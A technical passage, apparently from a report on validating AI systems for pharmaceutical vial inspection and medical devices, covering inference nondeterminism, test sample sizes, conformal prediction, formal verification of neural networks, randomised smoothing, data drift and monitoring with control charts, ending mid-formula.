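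*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the chip, which does many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different sequence each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects this common explanation as incomplete. In the lab's test, a chip multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time.

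The lab instead attributes the differences to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how its software divides up each sum. The server gives identical results for identical batches, but a user cannot control how many other people send requests, so the same note can get a different answer at a busy time of day.

The lab measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

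The lab then rewrote the software so that it adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one step, for example, it always cuts a list of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might cut the list into as many equal pieces as there are idle processors. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method.

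Rounding can also change how often a model is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. The variation disappeared when numbers were stored in 32 bits instead of 16. The same model's accuracy varied by only about one point on a test of 500 problems, even at 16 bits, so the larger figure is partly due to the competition's small number of problems. Models that write out long chains of reasoning varied most, because their top candidate tokens often have nearly equal probabilities and one early difference can change the rest of the solution.

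Because of this effect, a model with frozen parameters on an ordinary shared server does not fully meet the FDA's definition of a locked model. The model does not change with use, but the glossary of the agency's 2024 paper also requires a locked model to give the same output each time for the same input.

### Changes made by the supplier

Many companies use a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model with a newer version, store its parameters less precisely to save money, or change the instructions that accompany every request. If the supplier doesn't announce the change, the vial manufacturer sees only that some answers are different, and sampling or rounding could also cause that.

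*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method for detecting a switch to a cheaper or less precise model by comparing outputs that should be identical. The comparison is simplest on a deterministic server, where one different answer to a stored test note proves that something has changed. On an ordinary server, the manufacturer would have to send each test note many times and compare how often each answer appears before and after the suspected change.

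The FDA's 2024 paper repeats an existing rule of thumb for bought-in software, that a device's manufacturer remains responsible for the device even though it generally gives up control of the software's life cycle. The agency sees a similar problem with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by contracting for a fixed version, or by running a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers.

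### Determinism and reliability

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be unreliable. Kostić and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and they still lost accuracy when the wording changed. Given two reports about the same fault, a deterministic model may always answer "investigate" when the operator writes "leaking nozzle" but "close" when the operator writes "nozzle drips".

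Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. They ran each task five times, took the share p of successful runs, and scored the task as (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds all five times or fails all five times scores 1, while one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but suppliers do not let users set it for reasoning models, so sampling may have contributed to the inconsistency as well as rounding.

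Random errors can be easier to reduce than fixed ones. Suppose one model always misjudges the same 5 per cent of notes, while another has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging any note, independently on each run. If the manufacturer runs each note three times and takes the majority answer, the first model's error rate stays at 5 per cent, while the second's falls to about 0.7 per cent. Real models fall between the two, because repeated runs tend to fail on the same harder notes.

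Rabanser and colleagues point out that when a model fails consistently on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and work on them. Determinism also lets an investigator reproduce the exact answer behind a complaint. These are good reasons to want determinism, but it does not show how often the model is wrong. A laboratory balance gives slightly different readings for the same vial, and manufacturers accept this because they know how large the differences are. Draft EU manufacturing rules would nonetheless exclude probabilistic models from critical uses, which would not reduce sensitivity to wording.

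### How many repeats a claim needs

Repeating one input shows how much the answer to that input varies. The 3/n rule from the vial test also applies here. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the answer to a particular note changes less than once in 100 runs, the manufacturer needs about 300 identical answers in a row, or about 3,000 to claim less than once in 1,000.

A few repeats will usually miss a rare variant. Eight of the 1,000 Feynman answers said "New York City". At that rate, the chance of never seeing that wording is 92 per cent in ten runs and 45 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 373 runs. Five successes in five runs, the best possible result for a single task in Rabanser and colleagues' test, are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent. Their overall conclusions are firmer because they average over many tasks.

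Repeats cannot replace different inputs. If the manufacturer tests N notes and runs each one K times, the variance of the measured error rate is

B/N + W/(N × K)

where B is the variance between notes and W is the average variance between runs of the same note. More repeats shrink only the second term. Take 100 notes, 20 runs of each and a true error rate of 5 per cent. If the errors are purely random, the standard error is about 0.5 points. If the model always fails on the same notes, it is 2.2 points, exactly as it would be after a single run of each.

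The runs also need to vary as real use does. Three thousand identically worded requests sent in one quiet hour would miss the effects of server load and phrasing. The manufacturer could instead take 600 different notes, write each in five realistic ways and spread the runs over several weeks. If the model made no errors, the manufacturer should count each note once, because the five versions of a note resemble one another and so are not independent tests. It could then claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one note in 200 would produce an error when tested this way.

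## Testing and proving limits on input sensitivity before release

A test shows how a model behaves on particular inputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including untested ones, but that set is usually much narrower than the range of conditions on a factory line. The vial manufacturer will therefore rely mainly on tests, and can use proofs to cover some of the inputs the tests miss.

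### Testing in graded steps

Before testing, the manufacturer has to describe the range of inputs that the camera is likely to receive. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard from two international standards bodies on statistical tests of neural networks, calls this range the domain of use. Under the draft, developers should describe it, list the perturbations (changes to the input) that can occur in it, and set pass thresholds before they test. For the vial camera, the list might include lamp brightness between 80 and 100 per cent of its normal level, glass from two suppliers, and vials that sit up to 1 mm off centre. The manufacturer will add other perturbations as fault reports from the line reveal them.

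Engineers then change one condition at a time in graded steps. They might photograph the same 300 underfilled vials while dimming the lamp from 100 to 60 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Suppose the camera misses none of them down to 75 per cent, two at 70 per cent and 11 at 65 per cent. The manufacturer could then fit a light sensor that stops the line at 80 per cent. If the engineers had stopped testing at 80 per cent, they would not have known how close that limit was to the point of failure. They should also test the middle of the range, because errors may not increase steadily as conditions get worse. In the vial images described earlier, one of the lighting changes made a detector better at picking out defective images.

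Because the vials are the same at every step, the images form the pairs that the draft standard describes, which differ only in the condition under test. Engineers can use these pairs to measure input sensitivity without knowing the true volumes. If the reading for an ordinary vial falls by 0.05 mL when the lamp dims by five percentage points, the sensitivity is 0.01 mL per point.

A slightly dim lamp and slightly thicker glass may each be harmless but together hide the liquid line. ISO/IEC therefore requires testing perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations where possible. The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, three lamp levels, two kinds of glass and three positions make 18.

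### How many defective vials a test needs

If the camera misses a share p of underfilled vials, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent is about 3/n, which gives the rule in the first section. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, the manufacturer must test the camera on 2,995 underfilled vials with no misses. Full vials do not count towards this number. If one vial in a thousand is underfilled, ordinary production would yield enough only after about three million vials, so the manufacturer will have to underfill some on purpose.

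The conclusions the test can support depend on how far the vials are underfilled. A camera that catches 3,000 vials, each 2 mL short, may still miss many that are only 0.4 mL short. No camera can reliably sort vials just above the limit from those just below it. The claim therefore needs a stated range of underfilled volumes, such as 9.0 to 9.6 mL.

The manufacturer needs about 3,000 vials for each subgroup the claim covers. If only 5 per cent of the vials in a 3,000-vial test come from the new glass supplier, the test includes 150 of them. Even with no misses among those 150, the miss rate on the new glass could be as high as 2 per cent. Draft EU manufacturing rules, known as Annex 22, also call for test data that cover the subgroups.

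Two kinds of glass and three ranges of shortfall make six subgroups, and testing a separate claim for each takes about 18,000 vials in all. Each claim then has 95 per cent confidence on its own, but the chance that six independent tests all give correct limits may be as low as 74 per cent. Raising the joint confidence to 95 per cent takes about 4,800 vials per subgroup, or nearly 29,000 in all. The 18 combinations of lamp, glass and position would take even more. A manufacturer that cannot test that many vials has to claim less, either by accepting a higher limit for rare combinations or by keeping those combinations off the production line.

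A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would inspect 3,000 vials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. Allowing one miss raises the required number of vials to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The manufacturer has to choose how many misses to allow in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it starts with 3,000 vials, sees a miss and keeps adding vials until the result looks acceptable.

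### Letting the camera abstain

The camera can abstain when a reading is close to the limit and send the vial to be weighed. Suppose its reading error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 mL. If it passes every vial that reads 9.7 mL or more, it will pass about half of the vials just below the limit. If it passes only vials that read 9.85 mL or more, three standard deviations higher, it will pass about one in 740 of those just below the limit. It can reject vials that read below 9.55 mL and send those in between to be weighed.

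Each abstention means another vial to weigh. If correctly filled vials average 10.0 mL and also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 mL, the camera will read about 1.7 per cent of them as below 9.85 mL. On a line that fills 100,000 vials a day, about 1,700 would need weighing. The acceptance criteria therefore need a limit on abstentions as well as on misses, since a camera that always abstained would never miss an underfilled vial. Choosing the thresholds counts as tuning, so it must use different vials from those in the final test.

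Abstention works only if the camera is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If new glass raises every reading by 0.3 mL, a vial holding 9.6 mL will read about 9.9 mL and pass without further checks. Classifiers that output a probability have the same weakness. A system might abstain whenever the highest probability is below 0.99, but Thiringer and colleagues found that a new scanner can shift these probabilities. Under the ISO/IEC draft, handing control to an operator is an acceptable way to achieve robustness, and the assessment can then examine how well the system detects the conditions that should trigger the handover.

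### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets such thresholds from data, and its guarantee does not depend on how the model works. Suppose the manufacturer weighs 999 vials, records the size of the camera's error on each, and finds that the 990th smallest error is 0.12 mL. For the next vial, it reports the camera's reading plus or minus 0.12 mL, an interval that contains the true volume with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The camera passes the vial if the whole interval lies above 9.7 mL, and abstains if it includes 9.7 mL.

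The guarantee requires the 999 calibration vials and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them would have been equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest. In general, for n calibration vials and a permitted error rate α, the manufacturer takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

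The 99 per cent is an average over all vials. If one vial in a thousand is underfilled, the intervals could be wrong for every underfilled vial and the guarantee would still hold. The manufacturer can avoid this by calibrating on underfilled vials alone. It could measure 999 of them, note the highest reading, and pass only vials with a higher reading. The next underfilled vial then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

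This method uses a third of the vials that the earlier test needed, but its miss rate of 0.1 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 999 vials that the manufacturer might have drawn. For the set it actually drew, there is a 37 per cent chance that the highest reading is too low and the true miss rate exceeds 0.1 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 2,995 vials, as many as the earlier test.

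Exchangeability is a strong assumption on a production line. If the lamp fades after calibration, later errors tend to be larger than earlier ones, and the probability is no longer guaranteed. Self-modification causes the same problem even under constant conditions, because the calibration errors came from an earlier version of the function.

### Proving a limit: a two-neuron example

A manufacturer may also want to know that no permitted lamp setting, including those between the tested steps, can reverse a decision. ISO/IEC (2023), the formal methods standard in the same series, says that statistics can demonstrate robustness but proving it requires formal analysis. A formal method produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

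A very small network is enough to show how this works. For one particular underfilled vial, let x be the lamp's brightness, from −1 at the dimmest permitted setting to 1 at the brightest. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The system rejects the vial if the score is above zero, so the engineers want to prove that the score stays positive for every x from −1 to 1.

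Interval bound propagation carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. As x runs from −1 to 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The lowest score consistent with those ranges is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The result is inconclusive because the method allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which would require the lamp to be at its brightest and dimmest at the same time.

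Branch-and-bound verification removes this impossible case by splitting the range of x at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so the score is at least 0.5. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0, and the score is again at least 0.5. The two branches cover the whole range, which completes the proof. If the constant in the score were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the lower bound in each branch would be −0.1, and x = 1 would be a real counterexample.

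A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never more than (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 at every x, so the score is at least 0.5. Keeping x in the formulas accounts for one neuron falling as the other rises. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes interval bound propagation as the special case of such linear bounds in which the slopes are zero.

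Larger networks need both techniques. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of branches, so 30 undecided neurons could produce about a billion branches. Tighter bounds let the program settle most of them early.

### What verification tools can do now

An annual competition measures progress on this problem. Tools must determine whether a given network can break a given rule for any input in a given range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 30 sets of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) recorded eight teams and 25 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

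The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds, without branching, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. So a failure is often easy to find, but proving that none exists usually takes much more work.

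The competition problems include an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 inputs, close to the vial camera's 10,000 pixels. The largest network has 138 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. Participants propose the problems and vote on which ones enter the main track, so a success rate of 94 per cent does not mean that a manufacturer could verify 94 per cent of its images.

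One new set of problems gives a better idea of the accuracy lost and the computing time needed. Its proposer trained six image classifiers specifically to be provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the tool also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could alter the correct answer. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the tool proved that 35.5 per cent would stay correct under such changes. Across the six networks, about 5 per cent of the checks ran out of time.

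Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with hidden counterexamples, and in the longer term they want every tool to produce a proof that can be checked.

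Rounding can also make a proof invalid for the running system. Many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the running network rounds its results, so a score very close to zero may come out on either side. The vial manufacturer can allow for this by proving that the score stays above a small positive margin, not just above zero. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods requires developers to consider changes in arithmetic when they assess a network on its final hardware.

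When exact proof takes too long, some tools use statistical methods instead. Ladner and colleagues describe two tools, NNV and n2v, that can use conformal prediction. NNV's developers say this method works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size, by changing how the system uses it. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for every change to the image with a straight-line length below

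R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 0.58.

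Changing the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to that movement. If 99 per cent of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.58. Any smaller movement leaves more than half the cloud on the correct side, so the majority label does not change.

Suppose the vial camera's lamp brightens every pixel by 0.01, or 1 per cent of the full scale. Over 10,000 pixels, the change has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0, which is outside the guarantee. In the worst case consistent with these probabilities, only about 5 per cent of the noisy copies would keep the correct label. The real camera may still work correctly with the brighter lamp, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The largest uniform change the certificate covers is 0.0058 per pixel, about one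 and a half brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. For R to reach 1.0 at the same noise level, p_A must exceed 0.99996. The engineers can only estimate p_A by sampling. Even if every noisy copy received the same label, they would need well over 100,000 copies to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is that high. More noise also extends the radius, but it hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers certified 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12 per cent, using one whose ordinary accuracy was 44 per cent.

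Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, but an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000.

A certificate also does not establish that the label is correct. If the smoothed camera passes an underfilled vial, the certificate guarantees only that the camera would still pass that vial after small changes to the image. A larger radius is not always better. An underfill of 0.3 mL changed the earlier example image by a length of 3, so a radius above 3 around the image of a full vial would prove that the camera passes some underfilled vials. Each certificate applies to a single image, so the share of test images with certificates is still a sample statistic, and a claim about next month's vials requires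 the same sample sizes and assumptions as any other test.

### Certifying changes in lighting and position

A more useful certificate for the vial camera would cover the changes its lamp can cause, rather than every pattern of the same length. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value p with ψp + φ. The multiplier ψ and the offset φ are the same across the image, so the range to check has two dimensions instead of 10,000. The two-neuron example used the same idea, with the lamp setting as the input.

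*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to such settings. To certify stability under brightness changes, the system repeatedly brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount and takes the majority label. With a standard deviation of 0.05 for that amount, and p_A and p_B again 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula gives a radius of 0.116. The label is then stable under any uniform change of up to 11.6 per cent of the full brightness scale, regardless of the number of pixels, as long as none saturates. The certificate does not cover random noise or a moved vial.

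This direct method works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to one larger change. Rotating a digital image lacks this property because the computer has to estimate pixel values between the original grid points after each turn, so two turns of 5 degrees do not exactly match one turn of 10. Li and colleagues add a bound on the error from this estimation and certify 30.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. They also report that random brightness changes of up to 40 per cent reduced the accuracy of a then leading classifier from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent.

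Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method, Super-DeepG, rotates an image to a few sample angles and draws straight-line limits above and below each pixel's values. It then widens those limits to cover the angles in between, using a Lipschitz constant that caps how fast each pixel's value can change as the image turns. A verification tool then checks the network on every image within the limits.

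The same reasoning could cover the brightness settings between the graded lamp tests. If the tests are five percentage points apart, every setting between them is within 2.5 points of a tested one. If engineers could also prove that a vial's reading never changes by more than 0.02 mL per point of brightness, the reading at any of those settings would be within 0.05 mL of a measured value.

Dividing the range into smaller intervals makes the proof stronger. For handwritten digits turned by up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent of images with intervals of 6 degrees and 98 per cent with intervals of 1 degree, which included every digit the network had classified correctly without rotation. Certification with 1-degree intervals took 0.4 seconds per image, while an earlier method took 211 seconds on a processor without graphics hardware. On a harder set of photographs, with a network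 that had no special training for rotation, Super-DeepG certified only 18 per cent of images for turns of up to 5 degrees.

| Changes covered | Images | Correct without changes (%) | Certified correct (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, up to 2/255 per pixel | CIFAR-10 | 83.5 | 66.0 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Any pattern, up to 8/255 per pixel | CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 35.5 | Ladner and colleagues |
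| Any pattern, length up to 0.5 | ImageNet | 67 | 49 | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter |
| Rotation, up to 10 degrees | CIFAR-10 | 74 | 65 | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | Handwritten digits | 98 | 98 | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |

The networks in the table differ, so the rows do not show which change is hardest to certify. Rotation moves the image only within a plane, but a loose camera can also tilt. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers movement in three dimensions. It verified 5 per cent of handwritten digits and 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs for a camera that pitches by up to 5 degrees. For networks that read traffic signs, it verified no images under any of the six movements tested. Many of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, however, so a missing proof does not always mean that the network fails.

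All these proofs rely on a formula for the change to the input. A proof about uniform brightness doesn't cover an ageing lamp that dims more at one end, or a reflection that curved glass moves across the liquid line. One set of competition problems handles changes with no simple formula by using a second network to generate realistic distortions of handwritten digits. The proof then applies to real distortions only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

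Proofs about language face a similar difficulty. In another set of problems, the proposers generated variations of a sentence, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contained all the lists. The tools had to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the same label everywhere in the box. If the vial manufacturer did this for operators' notes, a proof would cover every generated version of "leaking nozzle", but an operator could still write a version whose numbers fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

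### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is not yet complete. ISO/IEC (2021) published part 1, an overview of existing methods, as a technical report. Part 2, on formal methods, has been an international standard since August 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. The text from that month was subject to change and could not yet be referred to as an international standard. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) lists a British draft for comment published on 2 February 2026.

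The draft of part 3 would apply throughout a model's life. Developers would have to justify any division of the test data into regions, so that they could not choose one that made the model look better than it is, and evaluate the model in each region against a separate threshold. During operation, they would regularly collect representative data and check the model against the validation thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a network continues to learn in use, they would have to assess the updated version on both the new data and the old.

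The draft leaves the thresholds to the organisation, which has to justify them from the task, the context and existing good practice. For the vial camera, the standard would require a documented limit on the miss rate, and the manufacturer would have to justify setting it at 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Testing against the 0.1 per cent limit needs about 3,000 underfilled vials for every subgroup, compared with about 300 for the 1 per cent limit.

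## When incoming data drift from the training data, and how drift is detected

The vial camera's test results apply only to vials like those in the test. After release, the glass, the lamp, the pump and the drug's specification can change while the camera's parameters stay the same. Some of these changes make the camera less accurate and others are harmless. The manufacturer has to tell them apart while knowing the true volume of only the few vials it weighs.

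### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be the image of a vial and y the correct answer, "underfilled" or "good". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and answer. It splits into two factors in two different ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each image occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given image. P(y) is how common underfilled vials are, and P(x | y) describes what underfilled or good vials look like. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines each type of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

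In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. A new supplier's glass may make every image brighter, but a vial with its liquid line at a given height is as likely to be underfilled as before. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. A better pump makes underfilled vials rarer, but they look the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not. If the manufacturer raises the minimum fill from 9.7 to 9.8 mL, a vial holding 9.75 mL becomes underfilled, although its image is the same.

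The same problems occur in hospitals. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the examples of new laboratory instruments that shift the values a model receives and new treatment guidelines that change how those values relate to patients' outcomes.

Which factor stays fixed matters as much as which one changes, because label shift also alters P(y | x). Suppose that 2 per cent of all vials are underfilled, but half of those with a certain borderline image are. If the overall rate falls to 0.2 per cent and underfilled vials look the same as before, only about 9 per cent of vials with that image are underfilled, because there are now ten times as many good vials for each bad one. A locked camera that reports probabilities would still report 50 per cent for that image.

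The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how people measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. This usage is common, but it hides the fact that a company can detect some kinds of drift from the inputs alone and others only by checking whether the model's answers are correct.

### What a rejection means when defects become rarer

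A hypothetical camera, less accurate than the one in the last section, inspects a line that fills 100,000 vials a day. It rejects 95 per cent of underfilled vials (its statistical sensitivity, which is different from input sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of good ones (its specificity).

| | 2% of vials underfilled | 0.2% of vials underfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Underfilled vials | 2,000 | 200 |
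| Underfilled vials rejected | 1,900 | 190 |
| Good vials rejected | 980 | 998 |
| Share of rejected vials that are underfilled | 66% | 16% |
| Underfilled vials passed | 100 | 10 |

When the defect rate drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the share of rejected vials that are actually underfilled falls from about 66 to 16 per cent. The camera works as well as before, and patients are safer. But operators who see that five out of six rejected vials are fine may stop taking rejections seriously, and a manager who tracks only the share of correct rejections may conclude that the camera has broken.

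A rise in the defect rate is more dangerous than a fall, but it looks like an improvement. If a worn pump raises the rate from 0.2 to 2 per cent, a rejected vial is more likely to be defective, but ten times as many underfilled vials reach patients. A validation report that gives only sensitivity and specificity would still be correct whether the defect rate rose or fell. The manufacturer therefore has to state the defect rate it assumed when it judged the camera good enough, and then monitor the actual rate.

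### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a model that did worse in use than its developer reported is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records. The model scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside evaluations.

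Drift was probably not the main cause in this case, though people often cite it as an example of drift. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. The two groups therefore had different values of y for the same patients. This difference has the same effect as concept shift, but it was present from the first day.

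Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on these orders can score well without giving the doctor much new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. The 2026 study compared both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better at all four, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

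Performance still depended heavily on the site. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. Michigan would catch fewer cases if it used Emory's threshold. Part of the difference may come from the local adjustment, which gave each site a slightly different model.

The study also contains a real version of the defect-rate example. At these thresholds the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of patients without sepsis at Oregon Health & Science University and 6 per cent at Emory. Yet the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis was almost the same, 26 and 25 per cent, because sepsis was nearly twice as common among the Oregon patients. Someone who compared only that share would have missed the twofold difference in false-alarm rates.

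### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For the vial camera, engineers could keep 1,000 images from validation as a reference, record the average brightness of each, and draw 1,000 new images every day.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, compares the share of images in each sample that are darker than each brightness level. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30 per cent of the reference images but 40 per cent of today's images are darker than a certain level, the gap at that level is 10 percentage points. If brightness has not changed, the largest gap between two samples of 1,000 images each exceeds 6.1 points only about 5 per cent of the time, so the engineers would conclude from a 10-point gap that brightness has shifted.

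At a 5 per cent threshold, a daily test gives a false alarm about every 20 days. If the engineers also test contrast, sharpness, the position of the vial and 16 other features, they can expect one false alarm a day. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.25 per cent for each, though this makes small real shifts harder to detect.

Very large samples cause a different problem. With 100,000 images on each side, a gap of 0.6 points is enough to trigger an alarm. The shift is almost certainly real, but it may be far too small to affect any reading. The test measures only how strong the evidence for a change is, not how much the change matters.

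Testing features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the samples as a whole by calculating how similar pairs of images are, often using a neural network's internal representation of each image. If images within each sample resemble one another more than they resemble images in the other sample, the two distributions differ. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, engineers can repeatedly shuffle images between the two samples and recalculate the MMD.

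Engineers can apply the same tests to a model's outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study of monitoring for clinical AI, describes a method that uses shifts in the distribution of a model's predictions to detect changes in how a machine captures images. It also describes CheXstray, a system for chest X-rays that combines scanner settings, predicted probabilities and image representations into one drift score. A single score is easy to monitor, but engineers still have to examine its components to find out what changed.

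### Control charts

A daily test treats each day separately, so it can overlook a small shift that persists for weeks. Factories have long used control charts to catch such shifts, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting when medical AI degrades, covers several. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance.

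The manufacturer already weighs 20 vials from each batch. If it also records the camera's reading for each of them, it can calculate the average error for the batch. With a standard deviation of 0.05 mL for a single reading, the average of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.05/√20, or about 0.011 mL. Let z(t) be the average error in batch t, divided by 0.011 mL. The chart starts at S(0) = 0 and follows the rule

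S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

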